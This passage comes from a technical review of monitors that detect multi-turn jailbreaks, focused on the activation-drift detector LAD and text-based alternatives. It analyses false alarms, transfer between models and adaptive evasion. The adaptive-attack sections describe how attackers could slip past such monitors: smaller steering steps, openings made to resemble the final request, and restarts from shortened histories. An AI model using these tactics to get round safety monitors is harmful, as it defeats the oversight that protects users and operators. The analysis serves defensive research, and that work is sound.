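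This problem is not easy to correct. Fomin removed the 16 directions in the activations that best identified the dataset. Average accuracy on held-out datasets fell by 1.75 points, while removing 16 random directions had almost no effect. Changes on individual datasets ranged from a gain of 21 points to a loss of 34. If the removed directions had carried only information about the dataset, removing them should not have lowered average accuracy, so some of that information apparently overlaps with the information that identifies an attack.

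*False Sense of Security* (2025) makes a similar argument about probes trained on one benign and one harmful dataset. The probes are nearly perfect on held-out prompts from those two datasets, but the paper cautions that this accuracy may be too optimistic and tests them on datasets not used in training.

LAD's five trajectory features could be less sensitive to a conversation's source than the activation is, because they leave out the activation's contents. But conversations from different sources differ in length, topic changes and writing style, all of which can affect drift. Training a classifier to predict the source from the five features alone would show how much they reveal about it, but Kulkarni's paper doesn't include this test.

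### The labels describe a script

LAD's tests include no attacks on the model whose activations LAD measures. Qwen3-235B wrote both sides of the synthetic conversations. The LMSYS chats are between people and older models, nearly half of them with Vicuna-13B. Kulkarni replayed these transcripts through Gemma, Mistral, Qwen and Llama and recorded the activations.

The main difficulty is that the "adversarial" label means the script contains a harmful request, not that Gemma or Llama would have complied with it. If Llama would have refused 90% of these requests, a detector could miss every attack that would have succeeded and still have a detection rate of about 90%.

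Successful attacks may well be harder to detect. Sheta and colleagues' gradient score detected many human attacks but did no better than chance on successful Crescendo conversations. LAD uses a different signal, so it might do better. A researcher could test this by running live attacks on the monitored model, keeping only those that produced a harmful reply, and comparing them with real chats of the same length.

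The training labels also matter. Labeling whole conversations raised LAD's false positive rate on synthetic data to 50–59%, and Kulkarni concludes that the detector needs all three turn labels. But LMSYS has no pivoting labels, and LAD's false positive rate there was about 5–7%, which suggests that two labels may be enough to control false alarms as long as each turn has its own label. Pivoting labels could still be useful for early alarms.

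However, turn-by-turn labels take a lot of work to produce. A company usually learns that a conversation was an attack only after something has gone wrong. It then has one label for the whole conversation, and someone still has to decide at which turn the steering began.

### Other models and other researchers

LAD works on all four models that Kulkarni tried, but each model needs its own classifier. A classifier that uses the full activation can't be moved directly to another model, because activations can differ in size. They have 5,376 numbers in Gemma 3 27B and 8,192 in Llama 3.1 70B. Even when two models' activations are the same size, as with Mistral and Qwen, the individual numbers don't represent the same things.

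The five trajectory features exist in every model, so Kulkarni tested whether a classifier trained on them in one model would work in another. The average F1 score was 62.7–73.1% when training and testing used the same model, and 50.4% when they used different ones. A classifier trained on Gemma did not transfer to any other model, but some transfers involving Mistral and Llama had an F1 of 61–67%.

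These scores are less informative than they look because attacks make up 54% of the mixed test set. A detector that flags every conversation would have an F1 of about 70%, and one that flags half of them at random would have about 52%. If Kulkarni counted F1 per conversation, a classifier using only the five features did little better than flagging everything, even on the model it was trained on, so it had little ability to lose in the transfer test.

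Differences in activation scale between models could explain much of the failure. If one model's activations are ten times as large as another's, its drift is too, and a cutoff that works for the first model will be far too high for the second. Dividing each model's drift by its average in benign chats might correct for this. The low scores show that the classifiers' cutoffs don't transfer, but activations could still move more during attacks than in benign chats in every model.

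Other internal scores also depend on the model. When Sheta and colleagues applied a gradient threshold from Llama 3.1 8B to Qwen2.5-7B, it flagged between 38.8% and 82.9% of ordinary WildChat conversations. In Fomin's experiments, probes caught 98.9% of the attacks in one held-out dataset on Llama-3.1-8B and none of them on a small Qwen model. A developer who replaces or updates a model therefore has to retrain the detector and test it again.

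As of October 2026, no one seems to have independently replicated LAD. The results on four models all come from one author, Kulkarni, who used the same conversations each time, so any flaw in those conversations affects all four. He offers the synthetic datasets to researchers who request access, but he says he will release the code only once the paper is accepted. The closest outside test is by Sheta and colleagues, whose gradient detector also did far worse on real chats than on synthetic ones. Their detector doesn't use activation trajectories, so the test can't confirm or refute Kulkarni's results.

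### How many alarms would be real?

Real attacks are much rarer than attacks in a test set. Let π be the share of chats that are attacks, d the detection rate and f the false positive rate. The share of alarms that are real is:

πd / (πd + (1 − π)f)

In its best mixed result, LAD detects 89.4% of attacks and flags 2.4% of benign chats. If one chat in 1,000 is an attack, 100,000 chats would include 100 attacks, and LAD would catch about 89 of them. It would also flag about 2,398 of the 99,900 benign chats, so only 89 of its 2,487 alarms, or 3.6%, would be real attacks.

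The table shows the same calculation for other attack rates and for Qwen's results on LMSYS alone, which were 55.3% of attacks caught and 5.4% of benign chats flagged.

| Share of chats that are attacks | Real alarms, mixed results | Real alarms, LMSYS results |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 27% | 9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3.6% | 1.0% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.4% | 0.1% |

In the LMSYS test, about 73% of the alarms were correct, but only because a fifth of the chats counted as attacks. On a service with one attack per 1,000 chats, the same detector would raise about 98 false alarms for every correct one.

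LAD would need a false positive rate of about 0.09%, roughly 27 times lower than 2.4%, for half of its alarms to be real at that attack rate. Such rates are possible in some settings. Anthropic's system for detecting help with weapons would have refused 0.05% of queries on live traffic, although that figure counts queries rather than conversations and the system covers a narrower range of subjects. Kulkarni doesn't report how many attacks LAD would catch at a false positive rate of 0.1%.

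A high false alarm rate matters less if an alarm only triggers a second check. Kulkarni proposes passing flagged conversations to a text classifier. If the classifier also flags a conversation, the system labels it an attack and uses it to retrain LAD. Otherwise, a person reviews it, which Kulkarni expects to happen rarely.

His own numbers are evidence against this. His diagram names PromptGuard, a small text classifier, as an example of the second stage. In his tests, it flagged 19.8% of attacks and 16.1% of benign conversations. If its errors are independent of LAD's, it would also flag about 18 of the 89 real alarms and 386 of the 2,398 false ones. About 96% of the automatic "attack" labels would be wrong, and LAD would be trained on them. People would have to review the other 2,083 conversations, or 84% of all alarms. A stronger second stage, such as the language model in the Gemini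 cascade, would be a better choice.

### Attackers who adapt

Attackers who know that a detector is watching can change their prompts until they get past it. Kulkarni simulated such an attacker by editing the recorded activations. He moved the activation at a chosen turn part of the way back toward the activation at the previous turn:

v′<sub>t</sub> = (1 − α)v<sub>t</sub> + αv<sub>t−1</sub>

Setting α to 0 leaves the original activation as it is, while setting it to 1 replaces it with the previous turn's activation, which makes the drift zero. He then recalculated the five features and ran the original classifier on them.

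In the earlier example with activations (1, 0), (1, 1), (3, 1) and (3, 4), setting α to 0.8 at the last turn moves the final activation to (3, 1.6). This reduces the last drift from 3 to 0.6 and the path length from 6 to 3.6.

Kulkarni first edited only the turns labeled adversarial. When he removed 30% of the drift, LAD still caught 88–89% of attacks. Detection fell below 50% only when he removed 80–90%, depending on the model. He argues that suppressing so much drift would also defeat the attack, because it would return the model to a benign state.

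#### Editing activations is not an attack

The experiment measures how much the classifier's output depends on the size of the last few movements. It doesn't show how hard LAD is to evade, because a real attacker can't set a model's activations directly and has to find words that produce the right ones. Those words might be easy to find or might not exist, and the simulation doesn't test which is true. Kulkarni acknowledges that he did not test attackers who write their prompts with the probe in mind.

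He also did not check whether the edited attacks would still work. He changed the stored activations and passed them to the classifier, but never had the model generate a reply from them. The claim that evading the classifier would make an attack fail is therefore untested, and there is some evidence against it. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that harmful replies at the end of successful Crescendo conversations had activations that looked benign, so a model can apparently comply without its activations moving far into a region that a probe classifies as harmful. Putting the edited activations back into the model and generating a reply would test the claim directly.

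In a gradual attack, the same person writes every user message, including the harmless opening and the steering that follows, so the attacker has some influence over every turn even without controlling the model's replies. The attacker can make the opening resemble the final request, which shortens the conversation's path, or divide one large step into several small ones. Kulkarni nevertheless calls the attacker who changes only the adversarial turns the most realistic, because "the attacker controls only their attack turns". In the example, half of the path length comes from turns that this version of the simulation doesn't change. Kulkarni also ran versions that edit the pivoting turns or every turn after the first, and describes the latter as an unrealistic upper limit.

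The 50% mark is also a lenient standard for the detector, because an attacker who can start again needs only one success. If LAD misses 10.6% of attacks and attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of ten goes undetected is about 67%. The real risk also depends on whether the model complies on an undetected attempt and whether the company suspends accounts after several alarms.

#### What happened when a model rewrote the attacks

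To test attacks that change the text, Kramár and colleagues on the Gemini team asked Gemini 2.5 Pro to rewrite harmful cybersecurity requests as part of a story, and used an automated judge to check that the replies were still harmful. The attacks are single prompts, and the detectors don't track trajectories.

| Detector | Original attacks missed | Rewritten attacks missed |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, mean | 13.7% | 47.6% |
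| Attention | 10.0% | 43.4% |
| Rolling-mean attention | 8.6% | 42.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted to classify | 8.6% | 20.7% |

Rolling-mean attention missed about five times as many attacks after they were rewritten. The language model also got worse, but less so. A few probes missed under 15% of the rewritten attacks, but they also flagged at least 70% of the benign multi-turn conversations.

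The team calls this set "adaptive red teaming", although Gemini rewrote each request only once and without access to the detector's score. An earlier version let the attacking model revise its prompt based on whether it had succeeded, but this did not work significantly better. An attacker with access to the detector's score could presumably be more effective than either version.

Kramár and colleagues explain why their methods do little against adaptive attacks by citing Nasr and colleagues (2025), who argue that preventing such attacks is extremely difficult and may be impossible. According to Fomin, Nasr's group used adaptive attacks to get past 12 recent defenses against jailbreaks and prompt injection (hiding instructions in text that the model processes).

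Most tests of trajectory detectors use transcripts collected in advance. The benchmark in Jain, Hartmann and Li's *Adaptive Adversaries* instead uses a live attacker, a language model that reads the defender's earlier responses and changes its approach in the next round. In the first round alone, the attacks succeeded 0% to 1% of the time, so a single-round benchmark would make almost any of these defenders look safe. The defenders are models that treat each message as a new interaction, whereas LAD keeps information from earlier turns.

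In a similar test of LAD, researchers would tell the attacking model after each message whether the detector had raised an alarm. They could then count how often the attacker got a harmful reply without triggering an alarm, at a threshold that flags few real chats. An attacker might respond by taking smaller steps, which would reduce the drift at each turn but might require more turns. It is unknown whether the total path length would then fall.

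## Does a detector need activations, or only a record of the whole conversation?

Unlike a per-prompt filter, LAD uses earlier turns and the monitored model's activations. Either could explain why it does better, but only the activations require access to the model's internals. Text-only detectors that keep track of the conversation have reached similar detection rates on other test sets. No published study seems to have compared the two approaches with the same data, labels and memory.

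### How to separate memory from activations

A fair comparison would train the same type of classifier on the same labeled conversations and change only its input.

| Input | Latest message alone | Conversation so far | Conversation so far, plus changes between turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | Embedding of the message | Embedding of the conversation | Embedding and its movement |
| Activations | Activation without any history | Snapshot probe | LAD |

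Comparing the columns would show how much memory helps, and comparing the rows would show how much activations help. The middle column is important because a snapshot probe already has some memory, since the activation at the end of a message can reflect every earlier turn. If a researcher compared LAD with a filter that checks one message at a time, they might credit activations for an advantage that came from having context.

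The text embeddings would also have to come from a capable model, because LAD takes its activations from models with 24 to 70 billion parameters, which can follow a conversation much better than a small text encoder can. To test whether the monitored model's own state matters, a researcher could run the same transcript through a different large model and use its activations instead. If they worked equally well, the benefit would come from having a large model process the text. LAD's tests are already close to this, because its four models processed transcripts that other models had written, and detection on the mixed test set was similar for all four.

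Kulkarni argues that text classifiers detect sensitive topics, while activations show that someone is steering the model, "a distinction invisible at the text surface". But a model computes its activations from the text, so they contain no information about the conversation that the text lacks, though they may make that information easier to extract. Activations also depend on the model's parameters, so they could distinguish a model that would comply with a request from one that would refuse it after the same transcript. A text-only detector has to give both cases the same score. LAD's labels describe the transcript rather than what the monitored model would do, so its tests can't show this advantage.

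### LAD's text baselines

Kulkarni trained two text classifiers on LAD's data. One uses TF-IDF, which counts the words in a text and gives more weight to words that are rare across the collection. The other adds a few summary numbers computed from the text.

| Classifier, mixed test set | Attacks caught | False positives |
|---|---|---|
| Word frequencies | 95.1% | 58.6% |
| Word frequencies and text summary | 93.8% | 46.3% |
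| LAD, four models | 85–89% | 2.4–4.0% |

LAD is the better detector here, since no service could use a filter that flags half of its benign conversations. But word counts ignore word order, so this classifier can't distinguish "the guard stopped the thief" from "the thief stopped the guard". The result shows that word counts aren't enough, but a detector that uses more of the information in the text might still work. A stronger baseline would apply a modern text encoder to the whole conversation and compute LAD's five movement features from its embeddings. *PsychoPass* has already computed path length that way.

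Another useful test would combine the word frequencies with LAD's five movement features, which are computed from activations. On their own, the movement features produce about as many false positives as the word frequencies do, and they are useful only alongside information about content. If the word frequencies could supply that information, LAD would need activations only to measure movement.

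#### Comparison with untrained filters

Kulkarni also tested three off-the-shelf filters. PromptGuard missed most of the attacks. LLM Guard caught 29.0% of attacks and flagged 27.9% of benign conversations, which is little better than flagging conversations at random. Lakera Guard, a commercial service, caught 95.2% of attacks but flagged 76.3% of benign conversations.

He used these filters without further training, whereas LAD had been trained on conversations from all three sources in the test set. He acknowledges this and says it reflects how a company would use LAD. The comparison may therefore help someone choose between the products as they are, but it is weak evidence about whether a detector needs activations or only the text.

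LAD's own results show how much this training matters. The version trained without real chats flagged nearly all benign LMSYS chats, which make up about three quarters of the benign conversations in the mixed set. It would therefore flag at least 75% of that set's benign conversations, almost the same share as Lakera Guard does.

The same problem affects Kulkarni's selectivity measure, which divides the share of pivoting turns flagged by the share of benign turns flagged. LAD scores 14.9 and Lakera Guard 1.8, but only LAD was trained on turns labeled as pivoting. Kulkarni also describes LAD's selectivity as 14.9 times that of Lakera Guard, although his figures give a ratio of about eight.

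### Is LAD's signal independent of content?

Kulkarni describes LAD's detection as "orthogonal to content", meaning it depends on how the activations move rather than on what the conversation is about. His main evidence is a sparse-autoencoder test in which removing 1,000 activation features barely changed accuracy.

Those 1,000 features are only 1.5% of the total, and all the activation features together account for 93.9% of the classifier's feature importance. LAD needs the full activation because the movement features alone cause too many false positives.

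Kulkarni interprets a similar result differently. Removing any one of the five movement features changed the detection rate by less than four points, and he takes this to mean that the movement signal is spread across all five, not that it is unimportant.

An ordinary change of subject can also move the activations a long way. For future work, Kulkarni suggests matching each attack with a benign conversation on the same topics and subtracting the benign drift from the attack's drift. Any consistent difference that remained would be better evidence that the activations reflect the attacker's intent.

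### Text-only detectors with memory

#### DeepContext keeps a running state

Albrethsen, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *DeepContext*, describe a detector from the company Highflame. A fine-tuned version of BERT, a small language model, converts each user message into a vector. A recurrent network then combines this vector with its state from the previous turn, h<sub>t−1</sub>, which summarizes the conversation so far:

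h<sub>t</sub> = (1 − z<sub>t</sub>)h<sub>t−1</sub> + z<sub>t</sub>h̃<sub>t</sub>

Here h̃<sub>t</sub> is a proposed new state, and z<sub>t</sub> sets how far each number in the state moves toward it. For example, when z<sub>t</sub> is 0.25, an old value of 0.8 and a proposed value of 0 give a new value of 0.6. This resembles an exponential moving average, except that the network computes a separate weight for each number at each turn. The network can learn to keep a warning from an early turn through several harmless messages. The final classifier also receives the latest message's vector, so a single openly harmful message can still trigger an alarm.

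The training data had 437,058 conversations, about 20% of them malicious. On a test set of 210 multi-turn attacks and 800 benign conversations, DeepContext caught 83% of the attacks, and 86% of its alarms were correct, so it must have flagged about 28 benign conversations, or 3.5%. Its F1 score was 0.84, compared with 0.67 for the best of the other filters.

The comparison doesn't show how much of this gain comes from memory, because Albrethsen and colleagues report no results for the same text encoder without the recurrent state. The encoder may be strong by itself. DeepContext also beat every other filter on JailbreakBench, with an F1 of 0.98, and memory can't help there because each test is a single prompt. Some of the test conversations in the comparison also came from datasets that had supplied other conversations for DeepContext's training, an advantage the other filters may not have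 had.

The median attack had seven turns and the median benign conversation had four, so a network that keeps a running state could also learn to flag conversations for being long.

Giving a filter more history did not help. Albrethsen and colleagues tested four language models on the full conversation and on only the last five turns. With the full history, F1 fell from 0.51 to 0.42 for Llama Guard 4, from 0.65 to 0.58 for GPT-5 Nano, and by 0.02 for Granite Guardian, while Qwen3Guard did equally well on both. The researchers attribute the declines to dilution. The filters could apparently process the earlier turns but did not use them well.

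#### A transformer over turns

Hu and colleagues at Zscaler, a security company, provide better evidence about memory with their hierarchical transformer. Its second module relates summaries of the turns to one another and can also look up individual tokens in any turn, including the assistant's. The detector drops the final reply before classifying a conversation, so it uses only the text available when the last user message arrives.

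Hu and colleagues kept the text encoder and changed how the detector combines the turns.

| Method of combining turns | Attacks caught | False positives |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the turn summaries | 75.6% | 4.6% |
| Looking up tokens only | 78.3% | 3.0% |
| Relating turn summaries only | 90.8% | 5.1% |
| Both | 92.1% | 2.8% |

All four versions receive the same turns, so having the whole conversation isn't enough to explain the best result. Relating the turns to one another accounts for most of the increase in detection, and looking up individual tokens reduces false positives. Some of the improvement over the averaging version may come from the second module's larger network, since the averaging version has only a simple classifier after the encoder.

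Hu and colleagues trained the detector on 98,626 conversations and removed test conversations that shared an opening or ending with a training conversation. But UltraChat, WildChat and other collections supplied benign chats for both the training and test sets, while many of the test attacks came from datasets containing only attacks. The detector may therefore have learned to recognize some sources, as LAD may have.

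The test set includes attacks from LAD's dataset, so someone could compare the two detectors directly by training both on the same data and then running them on those conversations.

The design keeps only the latest 24 turns and 256 tokens of each turn, which matters for both kinds of attack. A many-shot prompt of 33,000 tokens, sent as one message, would lose more than 99% of its text. If the software keeps the beginning of the message, as is common, the detector would never process the real request at the end.

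#### TurnGate reads the reply before the user does

Shen, Wei and colleagues (2026) argue in *One Turn Too Late* that a monitor needs the model's next reply as well as the conversation history. Two users might ask the same questions, but one gets only general guidance while the other gets the final detail needed to cause harm. A detector that uses only the users' messages can't tell these conversations apart.

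Their monitor, TurnGate, reads each candidate reply before the user receives it and decides whether to pass or block it. It is meant to block at the "closure turn", the first turn at which the conversation would contain enough information for a capable person to carry out the harmful aim. If it blocks later, the user already has that information, and if it blocks earlier, it may stop a conversation that was still harmless.

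Shen and colleagues use several scoring rules for early blocks. One rule divides the turn number of the block by that of the closure turn. If the closure turn is 5, a block at turn 4 scores 0.8 and a block at turn 1 scores 0.2. Another rule gives early blocks no credit. Both rules differ from maximizing lead time, which would reward an alarm at turn 1 most.

TurnGate's training data contains 8,000 conversations in which an automated attacker succeeded, 20 for each of 400 harmful goals in chemistry and cybersecurity. These are matched with 8,000 benign conversations that use similar technical vocabulary. An automated evaluator marked the closure turns, so the labels depend on its judgment of when the information is sufficient. TurnGate is a small language model, Qwen3-4B, fine-tuned on these labels and then trained further with rewards for well-timed decisions. In the reported results, it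 balances safety and usefulness better than monitors that don't read the reply.

Activations may have an advantage because they can contain information about the reply before the model writes it. SafeDream's risk score, for example, uses them to predict whether the next reply will be harmful. TurnGate doesn't have to predict the reply, but it can act only after the model has written it. A useful test would compare the two on the same conversations and measure how often SafeDream's prediction misses a harmful reply that TurnGate catches.

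#### TRACE reasons about the conversation in words

*TRACE* (Miah, Anika and colleagues, 2026) has the model that answers also check the conversation. Before each reply, the model lists signs of manipulation, such as gradual escalation or false claims of authority. It then writes a benign and a malicious interpretation of the user's aim, rates how plausible each is, and gives the conversation a risk score from 1 to 5. The model answers normally at 1 or 2, answers cautiously at 3, and refuses at 4 or 5.

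Miah and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on 4,000 attacks, 2,400 ordinary conversations and 600 benign conversations on sensitive subjects, with explanations written by Claude Sonnet 4.5. Across seven types of multi-turn attack, the average success rate was 14.5% against the trained model, compared with 74.9% against the original model and 31.4% against the best other defense. The trained model still answered 93.3% of the benign requests in tests designed to provoke unnecessary refusals.

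Five of the seven attack types also appeared in the training data. The results measure how often the attacks worked, not how often a detector noticed them, so they can't be compared with LAD's detection rates. They also don't separate the effect of the written reasoning from that of the additional safety training. TRACE does show that a model can use its conversation history to resist these attacks without a separate probe on its activations.

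Other text-based monitors use simpler forms of memory. *Cognitive Firewall* (2026) describes two. THRD combines the risk of each turn with a gradually fading record of earlier risk, and Temporal Context Awareness rescores the whole conversation at every turn.

### Accuracy, data and delay

The next table gives the best published results for LAD and the two text-only detectors with comparable figures. The false positive rate for DeepContext comes from the calculation above.

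| Detector | Input | Training conversations | Attacks caught | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAD, Qwen 2.5 32B | Activations | 2,625 | 89.4% | 2.4% |
| Hierarchical transformer | Text | 98,626 | 92.1% | 2.8% |
| DeepContext | Text | 437,058 | 83% | 3.5% |

The test sets differ too much to rank the detectors, but these results don't suggest that a detector needs activations to reach high accuracy. Scores for one family of filters show how much the test set matters. PromptGuard caught 19.8% of attacks in LAD's test and flagged 16.1% of benign conversations. In DeepContext's test, Llama Prompt Guard 2 caught 60% and, by the same calculation, flagged about 5%.

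LAD needed far fewer labeled conversations than the text-only detectors. This could be a practical advantage of using the large model's activations, which already encode much of what a text-only detector must learn to extract from the text. LAD may also have needed fewer because its test was easier, since the test drew on the same three sources as the training data. Training the text-only detectors on LAD's 2,625 conversations would help distinguish between these explanations.

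The text-only detectors can monitor a model that a company reaches through an outside provider, as long as the company has the transcript. LAD requires a self-hosted model and a new classifier for each model. TRACE needs no access to activations while running, but it requires retraining the model itself.

DeepContext took 19 milliseconds per turn on a GPU and 474 milliseconds on a CPU. On the same GPU, Llama Guard 4 took 43 milliseconds and Granite Guardian took 125, although Albrethsen and colleagues give 1,430 milliseconds for Granite Guardian elsewhere in the paper. Kulkarni estimates that LAD adds about 100 milliseconds per turn. The hardware and models differ, so these times don't show that using activations is inherently slower. Retraining LAD's classifier takes less than 30 seconds on a CPU once the activations are available.

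### How much history does an attack need?

Detectors that track a whole conversation may be tracking more than the attack depends on. Wei, Lee and Erichson (2026), in *Multiple Turns, Short Horizons*, took finished attacks and removed the attacker's earliest messages. They sent the remaining messages, unchanged, in a new conversation and let the target model write new replies. The "effective horizon" is the smallest number of final messages that reaches about the same attack score as the original conversation:

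H = min{k : ṽ<sub>k</sub> ≥ v − ε}

Here v is the original score, ṽ<sub>k</sub> is the score after sending only the last k messages, and ε is the allowed decrease. If a five-message attack needs only its last two messages to work, H is 2 and the horizon is 40% of the original length.

The 111 successful five-turn attacks from X-Teaming needed an average of 51% of their messages, or between two and three. Attacks from TROJail, in which a model learns to attack over several turns, gave similar results. For two-turn attacks, the average was 73% for X-Teaming and 68% for TROJail. A two-turn attack needs either 50% or 100% of its messages, so these averages mean that more than half worked with the final message alone.

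The attacker may still have needed the replies to earlier turns to work out what to ask later, as Wei and colleagues point out. The method may underestimate how much history an attack needs, because each shorter version gives the attack another chance to succeed by luck. If each of four shorter versions had an independent 20% chance of success, at least one would succeed 59% of the time. Repeating each version several times would reduce this problem.

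Attacks like Crescendo may depend more on earlier turns. In Russinovich and colleagues' swear-word example, removing the first question made the model much less likely to comply. The attacks in the horizon study also had at most five turns, so its results may not apply to much longer conversations.

#### What this means for detection

An attacker could use one conversation to work out the messages and then send only the last few in another. A detector that starts from zero in each conversation would miss the early steering. If the activations stayed the same, keeping only the last two messages in the four-turn example used to explain LAD would reduce the path length from 6 to 3, below an alarm threshold of 5.

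A failed attack can still succeed if the attacker restarts it from a shortened history. When Wei and colleagues did this with failed X-Teaming attacks, success rates rose by an average of 17.4 percentage points across six models, compared with 8.8 points when they continued the full conversation. A detector might therefore need to connect conversations from the same account, which raises privacy questions and wouldn't stop an attacker who uses several accounts. *SoK* (2026), a survey of multi-turn jailbreaks, recommends that evaluators report how much of an interaction the monitor observes and the earliest point at which the harmful aim can be identified.

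Early turns can still be useful to a detector when the horizon is short, because a message the attack doesn't need can be evidence of what the user wants. For example, someone might ask how to avoid a security check and later ask about its opening hours. The model might answer the later question the same way without the earlier one, but a detector with no record of the earlier question would have no reason to flag the later one.

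Wei and colleagues also retrained TurnGate with shorter reward windows. In the original training, each decision to pass or block received credit for outcomes through the rest of the conversation. Limiting this credit to a few turns, or even to the current turn, barely changed the F1 score once they had recalibrated the threshold (the standard deviation across windows was 0.16%). Shorter windows make training simpler, but this result doesn't show that TurnGate can work without earlier turns, because every version still read the full conversation.
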